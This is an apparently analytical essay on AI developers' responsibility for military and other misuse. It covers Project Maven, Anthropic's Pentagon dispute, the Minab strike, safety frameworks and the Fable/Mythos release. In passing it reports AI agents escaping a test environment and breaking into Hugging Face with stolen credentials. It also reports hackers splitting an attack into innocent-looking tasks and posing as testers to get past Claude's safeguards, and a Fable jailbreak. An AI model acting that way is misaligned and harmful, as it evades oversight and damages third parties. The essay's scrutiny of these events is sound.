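In spring 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Greene had ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the software it could easily use it to assist with those. They also wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", which fairly describes what Bandura called displacement. They answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were also doing military work by saying that this made the contract no less risky for Google. That answer concerns Google's reputation and does not address whether the military would have got the same software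 from someone else.

Some engineers resigned. In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and a few days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to develop weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said that Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Whether the pledge would have excluded Maven is debatable, because a company could argue that the principal purpose of software that searches video is to save analysts' time, which is how Shanahan had presented it.

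Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on goals including national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer lists uses it will refuse. Because the pledge was voluntary, the company was free to withdraw it, though it kept it for more than six years.

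Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing military and intelligence customers, took over Google's work on Project Maven. The protest changed what Google's engineers built and may have slowed the project, but nobody has estimated by how much.

### How Maven worked by 2026

Besides searching video, Palantir's Maven Smart System helps operators identify targets and choose how to attack them, according to Baker, who relies on public demonstrations and training material. Operators used to move between eight or nine separate systems and copy information from one to another. Maven puts satellite images, drone footage, radar and other intelligence on one screen. With three clicks, an operator can turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The possible target then moves through columns on the screen that represent stages of the process. Maven ranks the aircraft and munitions that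 could attack it, and an officer chooses among them. Depending on who is using the system, Maven then sends the target and the officer's choice to another officer for approval or moves them on to execution.

The army wanted to speed up targeting. About 2,000 people had worked on it during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in later exercises twenty soldiers with Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds per soldier. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a larger gain claimed by Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If those 50 people worked eight hours a day for 14 days, planning each strike has gone from 5.6 hours of work to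 about 14 seconds.

Palantir added language models to Maven in 2024, years after the core system came into use. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the American military used Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, in its 2026 war against Iran.

Accounts conflict over what Claude does within Maven. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), the system uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. Baker says that no language model does any of this. He says older software for computer vision and combining sensor data finds the targets, while the language model summarises documents and answers questions. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the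 Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists. The source had an obvious interest in denying it, and Baker could not inspect the classified system. But journalists who describe "Maven and Claude" together may be crediting Claude with work that other parts of Maven did.

Even on the fullest account, no single party had both a complete view of the process and control over it.

| Party | What it could see | What it could control |
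|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own model and contract, but by its account not how the military used the model | How it trained Claude, which uses its contract allowed, and whether to supply Claude at all |
| Palantir | How Maven worked and, through engineers who joined army exercises, how soldiers used it | What Maven showed its users and whether it looked for out-of-date records |
| Intelligence agencies | The records on each site and the images behind them | Whether anyone corrected the records |
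| Central Command, which ran the strikes on Iran | The target packages and any further intelligence it requested | What to attack, how quickly, and how many people checked |

Military secrecy at least partly explains Anthropic's ignorance, so its position is better than that of the virtual-reality engineer who was glad to be kept away from defence clients. But Anthropic knew about the secrecy when it signed the contract.

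### Two limits that the Pentagon rejected

Anthropic was willing to do military work. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). According to a later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

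In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands*, report three threats that came with the deadline: Anthropic could lose its contract, the Pentagon could label it a supply chain risk, or the government could use a Cold War law to get wider authority over its products. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He said the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

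Both sides said they opposed the forbidden uses, but they disagreed over who would decide. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He also wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of the military's operational decisions.

Parnell had a point, because voters can remove a government that fights a war badly but not the head of an AI company. But Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two purposes, as suppliers of many things may do, rather than trying to command troops. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor of digital ethics and defence technology at Oxford, told Channel 4 News that neither Amodei nor the department should set the moral limits, because international humanitarian law exists to do that. Under a clause that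 permits every lawful use, however, the customer's own lawyers apply that law. Toropin and O'Brien note that Hegseth had fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force a year earlier and said he did not want lawyers who tried to be "roadblocks".

Hegseth formalized the supply chain designation on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Within hours of the break, OpenAI had agreed to supply a replacement, and Sam Altman said that its agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and the use of force.

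The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering further review. In October Sankar said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations, and was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models.

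The majority of the court in Washington accepted that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered authorised. This is a problem for developers who want to prevent misuse, because contract terms are hard to enforce on a classified network and the dependable way to prevent a use is to train the model to refuse it. The court allowed the government to treat Anthropic's ability to do this as a reason to exclude the company as a supplier.

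### The strike on Minab

On 28 February, two days after Amodei's refusal, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab.

The number of dead is uncertain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Early reports gave higher numbers. On 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Two weeks later, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited UN and Iranian officials in reporting at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children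 under 12.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Torpey summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. American databases still listed the site as military, although satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven took in the site along with other candidates and recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it's unclear why. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm reduction teams by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from any of the teams reviewed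 the site.

These details come from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software or another office. The Pentagon had still not published its findings as of 26 November. Nobody has established whether Claude had any part in selecting the school.

President Trump said in March that Iran had carried out the attack. The Pentagon says the attack is still under investigation. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Middle East Conflict Attacks on Civilians and Harms to Children Must End* (2026) had already called for a war crimes investigation.

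Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim seems to be right under the contracts, since two people familiar with the agreements said the government keeps primary responsibility for the data. But after the strike Palantir added features that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said these features had already caught some anomalies. So the company could have acted earlier to reduce this kind of harm.

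That doesn't prove that Palantir was negligent. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so don't get them. A supplier can fairly say that it delivered what its customer ordered. That defence is weaker if Palantir knew that some users were relying on a check that did not exist. Its engineers worked alongside soldiers in exercises, and it employed former senior officers with clearances at Central Command's headquarters, so it was better placed than most suppliers to find out. Whether it knew is not public.

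Implementation harm and use harm are hard to separate here too. If Maven was never meant to detect stale records, it worked as built and the military misused it by trusting it too much, but if a targeting system ought to detect them, the missing check was a fault in the product. Palantir assumes the first view in its denial.

### What a human decision settles

Amodei responded in June, in a television interview with Bloomberg. He called the strike terrible and said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". But he thought the use had respected Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision".

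The Next Web objects that someone who doesn't know how the military used a model can't know whether that use obeyed the principle. This is slightly overstated, because Amodei might know that Maven's procedure requires an officer's approval without knowing anything about a particular strike. He also said only that he thought the principle had been obeyed. But he couldn't know from the procedure whether the officer had the time and information to make a real decision.

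Requiring a human to approve each strike does have value, because that person can be asked to explain the decision and, if necessary, be tried for it. Otherwise, commanders could blame a machine that no court can punish. Anthropic's refusal to permit fully autonomous weapons protects this accountability, and many companies would have found it easier to drop that limit.

Knowing who answers for an order doesn't establish what caused it, however. An officer decides based on what the screen shows, so a tool can contribute to a wrong decision without making it. Suppose that a list of 1,000 targets mistakenly includes ten civilian sites, and that reviewers with an hour per target catch eight of them while reviewers with a minute per target catch one. The first group approves two mistaken strikes and the second approves nine. Both procedures satisfy the principle that a human makes the final decision,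 though one is careful and the other is reckless.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, made a similar point to O'Connor, saying that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate. Even Shanahan, who had started Maven to give analysts more time to think, warned at a Stanford workshop in June that adding Claude could dilute human judgement. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked.

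Speed may not explain Minab, though. The building had been on a target list for years, so the military had plenty of time to check it before the war. The pace of the first day removed a last chance to catch an old mistake. If Claude only summarised documents about other sites, a rushed approval would not reflect on Anthropic. The company could say that its model wasn't involved, and would not need to argue that an officer made the decision. Amodei relied on that argument because he could not say Claude wasn't involved.

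Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the strike. Officers approved the targets, so the weapons were not fully autonomous, and the surveillance limit protects only Americans. The Pentagon's wording, which allowed only lawful uses, would on paper have prohibited an unlawful attack on a school, but it would have left the Pentagon to judge whether its own conduct was lawful.

### Baker's case against talking about Claude

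Baker thinks the discussion of Claude is a distraction. In the days after the strike, journalists asked whether the chatbot had chosen the school and could be trusted in combat. Baker answers that Claude had little to do with targeting, and that the Pentagon could swap it for another model by changing a setting. In his view, the important decisions were to speed up the process, to treat deliberation as delay and to start the war. He writes that calling the result an AI problem "gives those decisions, and those people, a place to hide".

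His best evidence is that militaries have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Analysts had the street address of a Yugoslav supply agency but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from three outdated maps. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved to the area, but the military's database did not include the move. Reviewers checked documents that all depended on the same error, which made the target look well confirmed. An analyst with doubts telephoned headquarters that night but could not name a specific concern. Apart from the number of dead, the sequence closely resembles the one reported at Minab.

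Baker also thinks slowness protected people. He cites a study by John Fyfe, an American officer, of the air operations centre in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where British officers led some of the shifts. They took longer to assess risks, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The comparison is suggestive, but the British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, which may have kept them away from the riskiest targets. If so, their slower pace explains less of their record.

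Sankar's remark that replacing Claude had no operational effect supports Baker's view that the model was interchangeable. It also gives Anthropic an unusually strong version of the inevitability argument, because the substitute arrived almost immediately. If Baker is right about what language models do in Maven, Anthropic probably made little difference to what happened at Minab.

He goes too far in saying that nobody was arguing about Maven. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the school, as Torpey mentions. His argument also doesn't clear developers in general, since he acknowledges that Palantir, a private company, designed the process he condemns. He shifts attention from the company that supplied the language model to the company that built the system around it and the officials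 who wanted it. Anthropic's executives also agreed to supply a system whose purpose they knew, and that decision is open to question however small Claude's part turns out to be.

### Protest, contract limits and knowledge of use

The 2018 staff protest at Google is still the clearest case of employees changing a large company's military work. It worked partly because Google needed engineers who could easily find other jobs, and cared about its reputation with them. Later protests at Google have achieved less. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2026, as Anthropic's deadline approached, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the same two uses. Both companies now supply the Pentagon. The letter asked for limits on such work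 rather than withdrawal from it, but supplying the Pentagon is still a large change for Google since it gave up Maven.

Protest at Microsoft had a more concrete result because journalists found out how the Israeli military was using the company's cloud. Employees campaigned for more than a year against Microsoft's work for the military, and the company dismissed several of them. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft looked again under the same rules, this time at its own business records, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it cut off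 some services to the unit.

Anthropic had stricter written limits than Microsoft but less opportunity to learn of a breach. It lost the customer and was labeled a security risk because of those limits. But the Pentagon also had to state publicly that it did not want to do either of the forbidden things, and officials may find a public position harder to abandon than an unstated one. However, a company that cannot see how its customer uses a model will usually discover a violation only from a leak or a news report, as Microsoft did.

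Knowing how the military uses its tools would help a supplier with this, and secrecy makes that difficult but not impossible. Palantir's cleared staff show that a supplier's employees can work inside a command. Anthropic could ask for a few cleared people to review samples of how the military used Claude, or for an account of the role Claude played in any strike that killed many civilians. The military would have reason to resist, because each additional person with access could leak secrets. Reviewers on a supplier's payroll might also hesitate to report anything that endangered the contract, and a supplier may have little power to insist on access if enough rivals are waiting to replace it.

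In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes a condition that the government could impose and competitors couldn't undercut. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system involved would be suspended from comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. The public would also get an explanation of the system's role. Hudson takes the idea from software companies that halt new releases when a service fails too often. The rule would have applied to Maven regardless of which language model it used, and would not require proving anyone's guilt first.

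In March, while the inquiry into Minab was still open, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme with secure funding. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Automated checks might well have detected a school with a website and a football pitch. But some of the staff had already relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, and they may trust it more now that it performs some checks. Lewis advised assessing the effects of each operation afterwards, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a tool makes things better or worse. The military has published no such assessment of Maven.

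## AI companies that warn of misuse and build anyway

Anthropic could not say what the Pentagon did with Claude, but it has never claimed that its models are harmless. The product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price and includes a warning that people could use the model to "create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also expect people to try to misuse their models in these ways. These companies don't deny that misuse is their concern, but they say that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that it is better for careful developers to build it than careless ones.

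In May 2015, some months before they founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they wanted a company more focused on safety. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet".

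Google DeepMind relies more on the expected benefits to justify building AI. Its founders spoke of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and the company now says it is working "to ensure AI benefits everyone" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). When Demis Hassabis wrote in 2025 that democracies should lead in developing AI, he was comparing careful and careless countries rather than companies.

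Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies all these models, was less comfortable. After leaving Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". This inevitability argument shows at most that abstaining is pointless. The companies go further and claim that the world is safer because they take part.

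### What would have to be true

The argument for building anyway holds only if a rival would otherwise reach the same capabilities and the company is safer than that rival. The company's presence should also improve how others behave, and it must not speed up the race by much.

The claim about rivals is easy to support today. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9 per cent on a software engineering test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 61.2 per cent. If Anthropic closed, its customers could switch to something similar. The claim was harder to support in 2015, and OpenAI's founders helped make it true by creating a second leading company. Anthropic's founders then created a third. The existence of rivals is a weaker reason for building when it comes from people who helped create them.

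It is more doubtful that each company is safer than its competitors. Anthropic gave up a customer rather than drop its limits on military use, which is fairly strong evidence that it will lose business for a principle. OpenAI's recent record is worse. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company disclosed in July 2026 that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's computers with stolen login details. Nobody had misused the agents, but the incident is a fair test of the company's care. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cited The New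 York Times; *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter.

At most one AI company can be the most careful, but to justify building, each needs only to be safer than whoever would replace it. OpenAI's charter promise could have settled the matter by obliging it to help a safer competitor. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects count as safety-conscious, and it still competes with Anthropic for the same customers.

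Anthropic has long argued that its example starts a "race to the top", and there is some evidence for this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy linking a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The British government was also pressing companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A careful company can also give dissatisfied staff at other companies somewhere to go. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and moved to Anthropic. His move may have helped Anthropic more than it improved OpenAI, which lost an internal critic.

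Competition also lowers standards. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, arguing that stopping alone would not help while others continued. xAI advertised Grok as the chatbot that would answer what its more cautious rivals refused.

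The claim about speed has the weakest support. Google rushed to release its own chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring but kept it for research. In 2023 it said that it had not wanted to accelerate progress, and that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Anthropic now advertises Fable 5.2 as "setting a new bar" in coding, finance and the sciences, so it is clearly no longer trying to stay behind the leaders.

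Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two", and companies used the time for safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). His company released its next models two months later. Amodei could answer that a slowdown works only if everybody joins, which was also true of the interchangeable face-swapping projects. Felstead favours cooperation between the companies, but notes that they may avoid a joint pause for fear that competition authorities will treat it as an illegal restriction of output. He wants the American government to clarify what is allowed.

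This is a good reason for governments to act, but it doesn't show that a company can do nothing on its own. Constantin reports that the House Democrats wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. They asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place. A leading company can evidently stop some of its work for a time, though it is unclear whether OpenAI's competitors used the time to catch up.

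Even if a company is careful and improves its rival's conduct, it may still increase the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careless company has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a model that someone uses to cause a catastrophe. A careful company enters the market with a 4 per cent chance, and its good example brings the careless one down to 8 per cent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is now

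1 − (0.96 × 0.92) ≈ 11.7 per cent,

which is higher than before. To break even, the careful company would have to bring its rival down to 6.25 per cent. The slogan "better us than them" suggests a choice between two developers, but the careless one usually stays in business, so the choice is between them alone and both together. The careful company might still come out ahead if it took over most of its rival's market. It might also do so if its models helped defenders, for example by finding faults in software before criminals did. The numbers only show that good conduct by the newcomer isn't enough to prove the point.

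### A good argument can still be a comfort

In Bandura's terms, the companies' reasoning combines moral justification, because preventing a catastrophe is a worthy end, with advantageous comparison, because almost anyone looks responsible next to a careless rival. The reasoning may still be sound, depending on facts about rivals, safeguards and speed. Bandura was describing how a belief affects the person who holds it, and a true belief can have the same effect as a false one. For example, an engineer who would otherwise worry about making a model better at biology can come to see each day's work as a contribution to public safety.

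People have little reason to keep checking a belief that lets them do interesting, well-paid work with a clear conscience. This one is also unusually hard to disprove from inside the company, because either situation seems to justify continuing: with rivals close behind, the company has to keep building to preserve its influence, and with rivals far behind, it has time to build carefully. Somebody who accepts the argument on its merits should be able to say in advance what would make them stop. Anthropic's original promise to pause was such a statement, which is why dropping it matters. The company's reason for dropping it may have been correct, but any company that preferred to continue could have given the same reason at any time.

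People inside the companies talk about danger, whereas many of the engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews avoided the subject. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviews were about using AI systems to do AI research, which 20 of the 25 considered one of the most severe and urgent risks. All the company researchers reported regular discussions of it at work. One was impressed that the leaders "talk openly about" such worries and encourage staff to think about them. An academic said that raising them in a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

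People at these companies do discuss this danger, but that does not mean they will give anything up because of it. In ten of the interviews, researchers mentioned financial pressure as a reason companies would release even models that could speed up AI research. A start-up founder pointed out that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Frequent discussion may make a company more careful, or it may make its staff used to the danger, and it is not clear from the interviews which is happening.

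The study by Field and colleagues has other limits. They invited 182 people, and those who agreed may be the ones most interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author devised the categories for the analysis, and the team used Claude to sort participants' views for some of the charts, although Claude's maker was among the companies under discussion. Nobody asked participants specifically about misuse, and a researcher who speaks freely about runaway AI might have less to say about a customer who wants help with a virus.

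### OpenAI's words for risk

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) gives a different view of how a company presents danger, based on OpenAI's published language. The researchers collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counting "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, and tracked how often each concept appeared every year. They also searched 180 of the company's research publications and closely read those that mentioned ethics.

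Only 16 of the web articles, or 3.8 per cent, contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, and the word appeared there in the title of his previous job at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word in their text.

| Concept | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
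|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe, safety | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

The word was more common in the research publications. It appeared in 31 of the 180, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics, and call this "significant ethics washing", which means using moral language in place of moral constraint.

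The evidence doesn't fully support either conclusion. The count for "ethics" peaked in 2024 rather than falling. It may also be too low, since the yearly figures add up to 16 although the articles must contain at least 21 uses. Correcting that would hardly narrow the gap with "safety", but a company that seldom mentions ethics is a poor example of one that uses the word as cover. The choice of word also doesn't show how seriously a company takes a problem. An article about keeping a model from helping bioterrorists deals with a moral question even if it only uses the word "risk". The study covers a single company, without comparing it to others, and only texts that the company chose to publish, so it can't show how staff talk or what they do.

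Technical vocabulary may influence which questions people ask. A safety team can measure a risk, compare it with a limit and approve a release without asking whether the company is entitled to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it. That ethical question has no obvious place on a list of tests. The technical terms are a mild form of euphemistic labelling, because they are accurate but leave out the company's decision to build.

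### Usage policies, thresholds and misuse reports

All three companies back their warnings with usage policies that forbid customers from developing weapons or attacking computer systems. Because they host their models, they can enforce these rules far better than the developer of an open-weight model can enforce a licence.

A safety framework limits what the company itself may do. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as giving a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards before releasing it. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for such weapons. Few of the developers in the earlier cases took such precautions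 before anyone was harmed.

However, the same company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results, and it can rewrite the framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient. Publication provides a partial check. Anthropic releases a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and safeguards, and outsiders scrutinize it. Mowshowitz (2026) headed one section of a review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". That complaint concerns models acting on their own rather than misuse, but Mowshowitz could not have made it if Anthropic had published nothing.

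In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts that had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). In November 2025 it had reported that a group it believed to be Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers divided the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they were testing a client's defences. Dividing work into small parts, which lets engineers overlook what a system is for, also hid the attack from the model's safeguards.

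Such reports make it hard for a company to claim later that it could not have foreseen a type of abuse. They can also help other developers recognise it, although some security specialists complained that the November report lacked the technical details they needed. A company reports only the abuse it has caught and chosen to disclose, so readers can't tell how much it missed. Reports of stopping hackers are also good publicity because they make the company look vigilant and its model look powerful.

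### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, "which allows us to make it available to all users". Organisations that do beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
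|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Subscribers and developers generally | Organisations that Anthropic has approved |
| Cybersecurity requests | If flagged, usually go to an older model, Opus 4.8 | Advanced abilities available to approved security teams |
| Biology requests | If flagged, usually go to another older model, Opus 5 | Advanced abilities available to approved life scientists |
| Price per million tokens (pieces of words) | $8 for input, $40 for output | The same |

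The arrangement addresses a problem that many earlier developers could not solve. A request to find the weak points in a program is the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief, so a filter that checks only the request has to block both or neither. Anthropic can treat the owner and the thief differently because it checks who the customer is. It checks only the minority who want the dangerous abilities, which avoids most of the difficulty raised by the virtual-reality engineer in Widder and Nafus's study, who thought that knowing one's customers "doesn't scale".

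The company also keeps the ability to revise its decisions. By default, it stores Fable users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which takes away some of their privacy but lets the company look for abuse spread over many requests. When the filter flags a question, a weaker model answers it, so a biology student flagged by mistake is better off than with a refusal.

Fable has the abilities of Mythos and relies on safeguards to prevent misuse, so anyone who gets past all of them has in effect obtained Mythos without applying for access. Something close to this happened with the first version. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a few organisations access to a preview of Mythos. It considered the model too disruptive to release more widely with any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It released Fable 5 to the public on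 9 June. Then someone found a working jailbreak, the United States government imposed export controls, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model. Fable 5 was back by 1 July with a new classifier that stopped the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

The quick repair shows the advantage of a hosted model, but the episode also suggests that Anthropic was too confident in June. It might have taken only ten weeks to solve a problem it considered unsolved in April, or competition might have made it less demanding. Outsiders can't tell which, but the failure makes competition a more plausible explanation.

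A filter that blocks 99 per cent of attempts could still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic might close the account long before the hundredth. The protection therefore depends as much on the monitoring as on the filter.

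Approving customers has risks of its own. A criminal may steal an approved laboratory's password or work there. The arrangement also lets a private company decide who may use a tool that could help defend a hospital's computers or break into them. A small charity with one security volunteer may find it harder than a bank to prove that it is legitimate. Anthropic has at least accepted responsibility for choosing its users, which most of the developers in the earlier cases said was not their job. There are no public figures for how many attackers the arrangement has stopped or how many legitimate researchers it has turned away.

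The release is also relevant to the claim about speed. It was Anthropic's first since an outside group reported on how far AI was accelerating the company's own research, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). Safeguards against hackers and bioterrorists don't address that acceleration, so a company can handle misuse responsibly and still make the race faster.

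### When staff object

Employees are well placed to notice when a company stops living up to its argument for building, and some of them object. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public letter. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that the letter received more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators who had disagreed about AI together behind one bill. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

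Coxon mainly feared that AI would escape human control, and took warnings of that danger as a reason to leave. The colleagues who stayed presumably think they can do more good inside. Senator Bernie Moreno objects to the warnings themselves, and accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing'*).

A resignation gets attention once and leaves the company with one fewer critic. Objecting from the inside is harder to sustain, as safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni found when OpenAI dismissed them. The news came out on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

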